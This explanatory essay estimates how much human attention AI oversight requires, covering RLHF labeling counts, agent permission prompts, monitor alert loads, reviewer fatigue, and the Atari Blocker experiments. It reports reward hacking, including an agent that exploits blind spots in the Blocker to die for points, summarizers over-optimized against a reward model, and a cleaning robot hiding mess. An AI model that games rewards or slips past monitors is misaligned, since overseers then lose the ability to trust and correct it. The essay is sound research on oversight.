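# How much human attention AI oversight assumes, and whether that labor exists

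## What an oversight budget is and how to count it

Human oversight of an AI system means people watch what the system does and step in when something goes wrong. An oversight budget is the human time that a particular oversight scheme needs, counted in labels, judgments, approvals or hours. Some of that time goes into training, where people's judgments shape what the system learns, and some goes into checking the system once it is in use. Many AI safety proposals involve people, and a proposal that needs more reviewers than anyone can hire is of little use even if the rest of it is sound.

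*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the problem its usual name. Among five research problems about accidents, it listed "scalable oversight", the problem of getting safe behavior out of a system when the true evaluation of its work takes too much time or money to use often. The running example is an office-cleaning robot. The owner wants an office that would still look good after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. Training therefore relies on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and a robot that hides the mess under a rug does well on both. The paper proposes making better use of a "limited oversight budget" by combining occasional true evaluations with frequent use of an imperfect substitute. It frames this as a variant of reinforcement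 learning (training by trial and error, with a numerical reward) in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of attempts but has to do well on all of them. As a first experiment, it suggests showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts. Its discussion of dangerous exploration adds that a system may try too many actions for people to check, or act too fast for them to judge.

The term's meaning has since shifted. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for supervising systems that may outperform people at the task in hand, which is a problem of competence more than of cost. Either problem can occur without the other. A reviewer may be able to judge every item perfectly but have a million of them, or may have all afternoon for one item and still be unable to judge it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to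 Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the cost problem would remain even if people with AI assistance could judge whether any given action was acceptable, because judging every action would cost too much in training and even more in deployment.

### Where oversight uses people

People come in at four points, and the units differ.

During training, people label the system's outputs. A label is one recorded human verdict on an output, and a comparison label records which of two outputs the person judged better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors averaged three to five seconds per pair. Their labels trained a reward model, a second model that scores outputs in place of the human, so people had to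 give feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

People also block actions as they happen. In the experiments in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched every frame of an Atari game and replaced any catastrophic move with a safe one. The present-day version is the permission prompt in a coding agent. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages. The coding agent pauses before a command, and the user clicks yes or no. An approval is one such decision on one proposed action, even if the user clicks no. Intervention is a narrower term that applies only when a person stops, corrects or redirects the system. The intervention rate is the share of actions, turns or sessions in which that happens, where a turn is one stretch of agent work between messages from the user.

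A third job is judging arguments. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and a judgment is one human answer to one question raised in the debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but paying an expert to read a whole contract for one training label isn't feasible. The hope is that the debaters will narrow the dispute to a few sentences, so that the judge needs to read only those.

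Finally, people read what a monitor flags. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that checks an agent's actions for signs of trouble, and an alert is one flag shown to a person. The monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a 1% rate yields 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions.

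The common unit for oversight budgets is an hour of one person's attention. Hours of different kinds are not fully interchangeable, because a batch of labeling can wait a few days, while an agent that needs approval can't continue until someone gives it.

### From events to hours

Whatever the unit, the same multiplication gives the hours:

human hours = number of events × share sent to a person × time per item

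An event is anything a person could in principle check, such as a video frame, a finished answer or a command. For agents, the escalation rate is the share of events sent to a person for a decision.

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a company runs 1,000 agents, each taking 100 actions an hour, and 3% of those actions are escalated to a person. That makes 3,000 decisions an hour. At 30 seconds each, they take 25 person-hours, so 25 people have to review without a break for as long as the agents run. Round the clock, that comes to 600 person-hours a day, or 75 eight-hour shifts. Checking every action would take about 833 people at once. A single reviewer could keep up only if the escalation rate fell to 0.12%.

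Twenty-five people for 1,000 agents is a supervision ratio of 40 agents per person. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts an older rule from robotics that gives the same answer. The number of robots one person can run is roughly the time a robot works alone divided by the time it needs from its operator. Each agent in the example works for 20 minutes between escalations and then needs 30 seconds, which gives 40. In the user studies behind that rule, however, the benefit of adding robots leveled off at about eight on a simulated search task. Requests also arrive in clumps, and a reviewer needs a moment to work out what each agent was doing, so the ratio in practice will usually be lower than the calculated one.

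Saunders and colleagues published an early form of the formula. Their overseer watched everything, so the share is 100% and the total human time is the time per label multiplied by the number of observations. For the game Pong, roughly 20,000 observations at 0.8 seconds each come to a little over four hours.

Designers mostly try to shrink the share of work that people review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends approval checkpoints matched to the risk, supplemented by monitoring, batch review and help from AI, with looser approval rules for agents that have proved reliable. How low the share can safely go has to be measured, and a system's accuracy is a poor guide to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from *READY or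 Not* (2026), a method for deciding whether a business agent is fit to deploy. Two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability target of 76%, so the first needed about a third more review.

When a monitor screens actions before reviewers see them, the share that reaches the reviewers depends on the monitor's error rates and on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose ten of the 100,000 hourly actions are harmful, and the monitor flags nine of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewers then receive about 1,009 alerts an hour, of which nine are real. At 30 seconds per alert, reviewing them takes 8.4 person-hours, nearly all of it spent on false alarms.

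The time each item takes also varies. Christiano and colleagues found that bundling many small events into one larger item saves time only while the items are short. Raters needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, but for longer clips, their time grew roughly in line with the clip's length.

### Whether the reviewer notices

All of this counts time spent looking. It leaves out the chance that the person who looks will see the problem, and for that one needs a second multiplication:

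problems caught = harmful events × share of them that reach a person × chance that the person notices

In the monitor example, nine harmful actions reach a reviewer every hour. Reviewers who notice 90% of what they see will catch about eight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and fewer as their sessions went on. At that rate, reviewers would catch about one of the nine. The company pays for 8.4 person-hours in either case, so hours alone don't measure oversight.

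Researchers fill the gap with assumptions of varying realism. Christiano and colleagues' reward model assumes a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer whenever the judge consults it. In the simpler version, the answer to a given question is always the same, and in the more realistic one it varies by chance. Neither model accounts for fatigue. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) does. Its simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called the reviewer's capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With the capacity at 50, the highest value Turan tried, someone checking 120 items an hour, as in the 25-person example, would reach the floor after 45 minutes. Turan chose the curve and did not fit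 it to real people, so the 45 minutes is not a forecast. Still, the assumption that a reviewer's chance of noticing an error stays constant looks hard to defend.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as reducing the likelihood and severity of harm. It treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a reviewer has to pick out signs of trouble from mostly ordinary behavior. A sign may never reach the reviewer's screen, or the reviewer may overlook or misread it. Even a reviewer who reads it correctly needs the authority and the means to stop the system. Extra hours help with only some of these failures. For instance, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who review only outputs cannot reliably catch an agent's errors. If so, the problem is what reviewers can see, and giving them more time with the same outputs will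 not solve it.

Adding a human reviewer may not improve results. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Its method therefore requires either a measured success rate for the human reviewers or an openly stated assumption about it. A simple way to measure that rate, recommended by *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is for operators to slip known-bad items into the approval queue and count how many the reviewers catch. The paper also recommends that operators set a maximum load per reviewer, and slow or pause agents, or add reviewers, when the queue exceeds it.

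### Assumed, measured and reported budgets

Figures for human time differ a good deal in what stands behind them.

An assumed budget is a number in a theorem or a proposal. The 2023 debate paper proves that the number of human judgments can stay constant however long the computation under dispute becomes. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the debaters can write out their reasoning in a form that people could check with enough care and time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer unit, the number of bits the judge must inspect, and shows that this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length for every problem debate can efficiently decide. Both results describe how a budget grows, but neither gives the time per judgment or per bit needed to convert it into hours.

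A measured budget comes from an experiment with real people. Christiano and colleagues needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task, and Saunders and colleagues needed about four hours for Pong. These numbers are reliable for the tasks they cover, which are video games and simulated robots. In *Trial without Error*, the Saunders paper, two of the authors served as the overseers. Researchers also extrapolate from measurements, and the results are assumptions. Saunders and colleagues calculated that the Pong overseer would have needed 110 days if the agent had rarely attempted the forbidden move, but they did not test this by running the experiment for that long.

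A reported budget is what an operator discloses about a system in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 73% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the company's public programming interface appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The figure covers real work on a far larger scale than any experiment, but "in the loop in some way" is a loose category, and Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls.

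The denominator of a reported figure also matters. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions in its coding agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Yet across all users of the product, experienced users interrupt around 9% of turns and newcomers 5%. These findings can both be true, because the first tracks interventions per session over time at one company and the second compares interruptions per turn between groups of users. Anthropic does not report how long an intervention lasts, so outsiders cannot calculate how many hours of attention the agents used from either figure.

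## Training on human preferences: from hundreds of labels to millions

The human effort behind training on human preferences is unusually well documented, because the papers that established the method reported how many labels they used. Developers use this method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), when nobody can write a formula for a good output but people can tell better outputs from worse ones. OpenAI and Meta used it to turn language models that continue text into assistants that follow instructions.

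### How the method works

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. They first collected several summaries of each post and asked a person which of two was better. Before seeing the post, labelers wrote down their interpretation of each summary, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. They then chose a summary and marked their confidence on a nine-point scale.

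The researchers next trained a reward model to predict those choices. It takes a post and a summary and returns a score. A formula turns the scores of two summaries, A and B, into a predicted probability:

probability that a person prefers A = e^score(A) / (e^score(A) + e^score(B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The training algorithm penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the summary the person chose, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. Christiano and colleagues had used the same formula for video clips, adding up the scores of the moments in each clip.

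In the last step, the summarizer writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Nobody has to read these summaries. But the reward model has learned from a limited range of examples, and its scores become unreliable once the summarizer starts writing very different text. The researchers therefore subtracted a charge for straying:

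reward = score − β × log(probability of the summary under the new model / its probability under the original model)

The number β sets the size of the penalty. Increasing it keeps the summarizer closer to its starting point but leaves less room to raise its score. After training, developers can collect comparisons of the new model's outputs and repeat the process.

### One label, many scores

Training a reward model lets human labels affect the scores of outputs that no one has reviewed. Each label compares two outputs, but training on it changes the parameters that the model uses to score every output. If labelers keep preferring summaries that include the poster's question, the scores of other summaries also shift, depending on whether they include one.

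Stiennon and colleagues' data set contains 64,832 comparisons. In a single training run, the reward model scored a million summaries, about 15 for every comparison. People judging a million summaries at two minutes each would have needed about 33,000 hours, and would have had to start again for the next run. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general instructions and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The reward model learned from human rankings of answers to 33,207 prompts. It then scored 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts without human labels, or roughly eight answers per ranked prompt. These ratios only reflect how long the researchers chose to train, and a developer with more computing power could raise them as long as the scores stay meaningful.

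Christiano and colleagues reported that their method cut the human feedback needed in their 2017 experiments by roughly three orders of magnitude. They also tried to get more out of each label by training three reward models and asking people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. This did not reliably improve performance, and it made performance worse on some tasks.

A reward model repeats its mistakes across every summary it scores, so a bias toward long summaries affects all million judgments instead of only those one labeler makes. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether others preferred the edited versions. When the edits made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time.

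Collecting more labels of the same kind is a slow way to fix this. In the same work, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%. Part of the difficulty is that two labelers comparing the same pair agreed only 72% of the time. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but required three times as much labor. The researchers mostly collected one label per pair so they could cover more pairs.

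### The counts from 2017 to 2023

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that name, reports 1,418,091 human comparisons, almost 1,600 times as many as a simulated robot had needed to learn a backflip six years earlier. The systems in the table are all several generations old, so the figures do not describe current practice.

| Source | What people judged | Number | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
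| Christiano and colleagues, simulated backflip | Pairs of video clips | 900 | Under an hour, reported |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari, per game | Pairs of video clips | 5,500 | About 5 hours, reported |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs of summaries | 64,832 | "Thousands of labeler hours", reported |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 | About 5,500 hours, assuming 10 minutes each |
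| *Llama 2* | Pairs of chat replies | 1,418,091 | About 71,000 hours, assuming 3 minutes each |

Each summarization comparison took 1.9 minutes if "thousands" of hours means 2,000, and 4.6 minutes if it means 5,000.

The ten minutes per prompt for InstructGPT is a guess based on what the job involved. Labelers rated every answer from one to seven, answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it (whether it gave harmful advice, for example), and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. At that pace, the work took about 5,500 hours, or 138 hours for each of the roughly 40 contractors, which is about three and a half working weeks. At five minutes per prompt, it would have taken half as long.

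Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36. The 33,207 rankings therefore contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus ties. But those pairs overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The table counts rankings because counting pairs would overstate how much people contributed.

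Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two replies and recorded which was better and by how much. The replies averaged 234 tokens (word fragments) each, or around 350 words for the two. Three minutes per comparison seems reasonable, which gives about 71,000 hours, or 35 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. One minute would give 24,000 hours and five minutes 118,000. Even the lowest estimate is far more labor than any of the earlier papers used. As the number of items grew, so did the time per item, from about four seconds for a pair of clips to minutes for a pair of chat replies.

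These counts exclude the example answers that people wrote by hand for an earlier stage of training. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Meta stopped collecting handwritten answers at 27,540 because the model's own were often as good. It then shifted the human effort to comparing the model's answers.

### What has replaced human labels, and what it leaves for people

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested how far a model could take over the labeling. They wrote 16 principles about harmful answers, including one to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests using these principles, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. The new model then produced pairs of answers, and a model chose the less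 harmful answer in each pair according to a principle drawn at random. Such choices are AI feedback, meaning labels or scores that come from a model instead of a person. The researchers trained a reward model on them in the usual way.

This method removed all the human comparisons about harm. Crowdworkers who were asked to favor answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones preferred the resulting model to earlier models trained on human harm labels. The method also made policy changes easier, since a developer who revises its idea of harm can edit the principles and rerun the labeling.

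People still supplied 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model, which learned from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons about harm. Crowdworkers also wrote 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke bad answers, and testing the finished models took another 18,409 human comparisons. The model that wrote the critiques had itself been trained on human comparisons, so some of the older labels indirectly influenced the AI feedback. The researchers say that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that a wider group should redo them.

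Counts published in 2025 show a further shift toward machine labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a Chinese reasoning model, reports training a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs that the developers generated by prompting DeepSeek-V3, another of their models. A separate safety reward model used 106,000 prompts, each with an answer marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used about 420,000 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled 80,000 of them, another 80,000 came from an existing collection, and a program checked answers against fixed rules for part of the rest. In such a pipeline, people are left to write the guidelines, choose the prompts and decide whether the labeling model is good enough.

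Another substitute is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grader, typically a model, checks an answer against. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of feedback for training in areas where no program can verify the answer. An expert writes a rubric once per question, and the grader can then apply it to any number of answers. This spares people from judging individual answers but requires expert labor, which is scarcer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gets around the shortage of experts in medicine and science by having models write the rubrics, 7 to 20 items each, from reference answers, which still have to be trustworthy.

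Human preferences can also help train a model that writes grading rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a separate rubric for each research question, and uses people's choices between finished reports to tell good rubrics from bad ones. In its experiments, these preferences were the main training signal, and a model's quality scores were secondary.

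Training on automatically checkable answers removes the most human judgment. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests, so neither a person nor a reward model has to judge the output. *K2-Think* (2025) used nearly 92,000 prompts with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and work with tables, and describes this approach as cheaper and simpler than training on preferences. People still have to build the tasks, remove duplicates and design the checks. The approach also works only for tasks with a checkable result, which excludes much of what the Constitutional AI labels covered, such as whether a refusal is preachy.

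When a model does the judging, people still have to check its judgments, but this can take very little human work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies what happens when a model learns to exploit a deliberately biased grader, using an unbiased AI judge as the reference. The researchers called dense human feedback throughout training infeasible, so two of them checked the reference judge on 24 randomly sampled evaluation steps, which they split between them. Its scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a scale from zero to one. This is reassuring about typical outputs but is weak evidence about rare mistakes, which are likely to come up in a long training run.

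*Reverse Supervision at Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that the human contribution can shrink but never reach zero. It reasons that n unlabeled items with two possible labels each can be labeled in 2^n ways, so no realistic increase in computing speed would let a machine find the right labeling by trying them all. This is true but proves little, because AI feedback starts from a model that has already learned from a great deal of human text, so it doesn't have to search blindly. The paper's list of the jobs left for people is more useful: setting the objective, supplying a small trusted set of examples, and checking for drift and failures.

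### Is the human share falling?

The share of preference labels that come from people has clearly fallen. People made all the comparisons used for the Reddit summaries and InstructGPT, and 43% of those used in Constitutional AI. DeepSeek generated its helpfulness pairs with a model.

Labor also seems to be falling as a share of the cost, although the figures are rough. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $36 in labor, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing. Labor was therefore almost 60% of the total, and they concluded that further savings on labels would soon stop mattering. Training the 2020 summarizer with reinforcement learning took 320 GPU-days (days of work by one AI chip), which would cost about $15,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The 2,000 hours of labeling would cost at least $30,000 at an assumed $15 an hour.

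The only recent figures available for comparison are company-wide totals. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a forecast of $500 million for training data in the year of the report, and states that OpenAI expected to spend less in future. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and another $1 billion on research compute. Data would make up about a seventh of the combined spending on data and training compute, excluding research compute. The data and compute figures may well cover different years. "Training data" can also include licensed text and other things that involve no labeling, so the share spent on human judgment is probably smaller still.

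Total hours of human work can rise even as the human share falls. At an assumed $50 an hour, the estimated 71,000 hours for Meta's comparisons would cost about $3.5 million, or 0.7% of OpenAI's $500 million data budget. If OpenAI spends more than that on people's judgments, it buys more hours in a year than Meta needed for Llama 2. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI trains several models a year, but even for ten models the threshold would be only 7%. AI feedback has reduced the human work behind each score, but it seems doubtful that it has reduced the total, at least at the largest companies. The section on qualified reviewers covers what these hours cost and who is available to work them.

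### When training outruns the labels

There is a serious argument that labels have to be collected repeatedly. A reward model is reliable on outputs like the ones people labeled, and training pushes the system toward outputs unlike them. If the reward model scores some bad outputs highly, training will tend to steer the system toward those outputs. If this argument is right, every round of improvement needs fresh labels, and the human labor needed for oversight grows with the amount of training.

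The evidence for this is good. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, one agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies repeated endlessly. They concluded that labeling has to continue during training, though at a declining rate. In their schedule, the labeling rate fell by about half each time the length of training doubled. Stiennon and colleagues varied the penalty for straying from the original summarization model and asked people to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse while their predicted quality kept rising, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

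*Llama 2* explains that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on outputs from a newer version of the chat model. Meta therefore gathered labels in weekly batches and collected new comparisons from the latest version before each round of training. It went through five successive versions of the chat model, so some of the 1.4 million comparisons were needed to keep the labels up to date.

AI feedback can fail in the same way. Models that Bai and colleagues trained for too long became overly harsh, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

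Developers can respond by keeping the model close to the outputs people labeled. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and a penalty for diverging from those models kept the final model close to them. Labelers still preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. This approach works, but it limits how much training can change the model, and that limit matters more as developers put more computing power into reinforcement learning.

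Fresh labels don't have to come from people. A labeling model can label the newest outputs as soon as they appear, and a test suite's results don't depend on the system's style. When the Constitutional AI models became preachy, the researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and behavior seemed to improve without a new round of human comparisons about harm. But I don't see how that fix could have started without a person reading the answers and finding them off-putting.

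How much reading it takes to find an exploit depends on how common the exploit is. If it shows up in one output in a thousand, a reader needs about 3,000 random outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. If it shows up in one output in ten, 29 outputs give the same chance and take about an hour. Since training reinforces whatever scores well, many exploits become common and easy to find. The hard ones to find are those that stay rare and those that look like good answers to the reader.

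## Blocking catastrophes during training: the Atari experiments

Bad outputs are tolerable in preference training because people compare them after the fact, and a poor summary of a Reddit post hurts nobody. But a system that acts in the world can do lasting damage the first time it tries something. This is hard to avoid in reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns by trial and error usually has to make a mistake, or a very similar one, before it can learn not to. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a person could block every disastrous action before it reached the environment, and eventually hand the job to a machine.

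### How the blocking worked

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means keeping away from the Coyote that chases it.

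For about four and a half hours, a human overseer watched a slowed-down game and replaced forbidden actions with safe ones. The agent received a penalty each time. The researchers then trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, on the record of what the overseer had stopped. The Blocker scored each proposed action and blocked those above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to miss as few forbidden actions as possible, accepting that it would also block some harmless ones. The Blocker then replaced the overseer, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

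A last-moment change of course could prevent all the forbidden outcomes in these experiments, but many accidents can't be prevented that late. When an agent loses a point in Pong, the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and only an overseer who understands the game would spot it. The scheme also needs an environment slow enough for a person to step in, which rules out inherently fast tasks.

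### What the Blocker caught and missed

Without any oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents with other designs, and even on one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Four hours of one person's work can therefore protect a whole series of agents on the same task, so the human time needed per agent may be much smaller than the total.

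Penalties alone reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them. For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked after the overseer left. Their catastrophe rate dropped to a low level and stayed there. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving penalties, and further training gradually erases what it learned from them. Even after one agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%. Attempts at forbidden moves stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and randomness. An agent that is still learning therefore needs continuous blocking, and the human overseer can leave only because the Blocker continues to provide it.

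Road Runner was harder because an agent can score more by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the second. The agent can therefore benefit from any death that the Blocker fails to recognize, and it has a good chance of finding one by exploring at random for millions of frames. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths low for most of the run. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, and deaths climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

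The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames the Blocker had learned from, then retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight. This twentyfold improvement took less than a tenth of the original human time, and it suggests that a few bad labels had caused many of the deaths. But the new rate still means one death every 10,000 frames, or about 1,600 over 16 million frames, and the method was intended to allow none. The researchers also diagnosed the problem by watching videos of deaths that had already happened, which is acceptable in a video game but anywhere else defeats the purpose of blocking catastrophes.

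### Why a safer agent costs more to oversee

Most of what the overseer watches is uneventful, but the Blocker needs examples of the thing it has to block. Saunders and colleagues therefore split the number of observations in their cost formula into two factors:

C = t × ρ × N

C is the total human time, t is the seconds a person spends on each observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the Blocker.

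In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so the human time was 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about four hours. The total is low because a beginner blunders often. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to keep out of the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is the 110 days mentioned earlier if someone watches around the clock. One person working full-time hours would need roughly 16 months.

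The rule was equally simple in both cases, and only the agent's behavior differed. The overseer collected an example about every two minutes with the beginner, but would find one only about every 22 hours with the careful agent. Each further example costs more as the agent gets safer, and as with any check for rare failures, nearly all the money is spent on watching when nothing goes wrong.

An agent that already avoids the forbidden zone still needs a Blocker because its good record comes from a similar environment and may not carry over to the new one. Even one forbidden move in 100,000 frames is too many if the move is catastrophic. Most systems that a company would consider deploying probably also fail too often, even though they fail rarely.

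Reducing either of the other two factors alone could still leave more than a week of oversight. The researchers estimate that the fastest possible human judgment takes about 0.1 seconds, and at that speed the careful agent would still take 14 days. A modern classifier might need far fewer than 120 examples, but even with ten, oversight would take about nine days at the original pace.

Catastrophes can also be rare because the agent takes a long time to reach them. Suppose walking off a ledge counts as the catastrophe in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms. The overseer has to keep watching until the agent has reached every room that contains a ledge. The researchers thought this might take 2017 algorithms about 100 million frames, and they put the human time at a year or more. A year looks optimistic, since it allows only a third of a second per frame. At the Pong overseer's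 pace, the job would take two and a half years around the clock, or 11 years of full-time work. Algorithms that explore faster would reduce the total, but a game with more rooms would increase it.

### Making failures common on purpose

If oversight takes so much human labor because failures are rare, an obvious remedy is to make failures common while the person is still watching. Saunders and colleagues suggested having agents explore aggressively at the start so that they run into trouble early. They also suggested giving the agent a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the result of each action. Such an agent might work out that an action is catastrophic without trying it, much as chemists avoid substances that no human has ever been exposed to.

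*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combined the two ideas on simulated tasks. In PuckWorld, a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to avoid a bar. In two further tasks, a four-legged robot called Ant has to run without hitting a barrier or an obstacle. Before each action, the agent used its world model to predict the next several steps, and a Blocker trained on human labels checked the predicted states. If the Blocker classified any of them as dangerous, a planning program chose a different action. Looking several steps ahead matters for a puck with weak brakes because it has to start slowing down well before the forbidden area.

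To keep ρ low, they sometimes started the agent right next to an obstacle. They also withheld the penalty for catastrophes during the oversight phase so that the agent would not quickly learn to stay away. Oversight took about three hours for PuckWorld and Reacher and about five for Ant, compared with four for Pong. Each judgment was very easy and took 0.1 seconds, but three hours then amounts to 108,000 labels and five hours to 180,000, between five and nine times as many as in Pong.

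The world model helped the Blocker prevent more catastrophes. In PuckWorld, catastrophes fell almost to zero, even when the puck had weak brakes. The 2017 scheme, which Xu and colleagues adapted for comparison, worked only when the puck could stop at once. In the remaining tasks, the new method had fewer catastrophes than the alternatives but did not eliminate them. The Blocker still learned from states that a person had labeled as catastrophic, so the hope that an agent could learn about catastrophes without a person showing it examples remained untested.

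Starting an agent beside a hazard is easy in a simulator, but with a real vehicle or a live computer network, someone would have to stage the near-disasters safely. The method also requires someone to know where the hazards are, so it helps least with failures nobody has thought of.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The overseer could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations, and return when it is about to enter, say, a new room in Montezuma's Revenge. Saunders and colleagues stipulated that whatever decides when to call the overseer must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Several theorists have since studied agents that decide for themselves when to ask a mentor to choose an action, instead of having an overseer watch everything.

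*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that can ask a mentor. The agent holds many possible models of the world and assigns a probability to each. It takes the most probable models until they cover a set share of the total, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result among those models. Plans that nobody has tried usually look terrible in at least one of these models, so the agent avoids them. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent randomly draws a guess about the world and the mentor, and asks if the mentor would do better by a sufficient margin under that guess.

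They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. They also prove that, with high probability, the agent will never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers cannot define that event. Mentoring is less demanding than blocking because a mentor only has to act safely. An overseer who blocks actions has to recognize a dangerous plan by looking at it, which may be impossible if the plan is complicated.

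However, no real machine has enough computing power to run the agent as defined. It is also hard to estimate the mentor's workload from the theorem, because Cohen and Hutter show that the probability of asking falls to zero, but not how fast. If the probability at step t is 1/√t, the agent asks about 2,000 times in its first million steps, compared with more than 70,000 times if it is 1/ln t, which also falls to zero.

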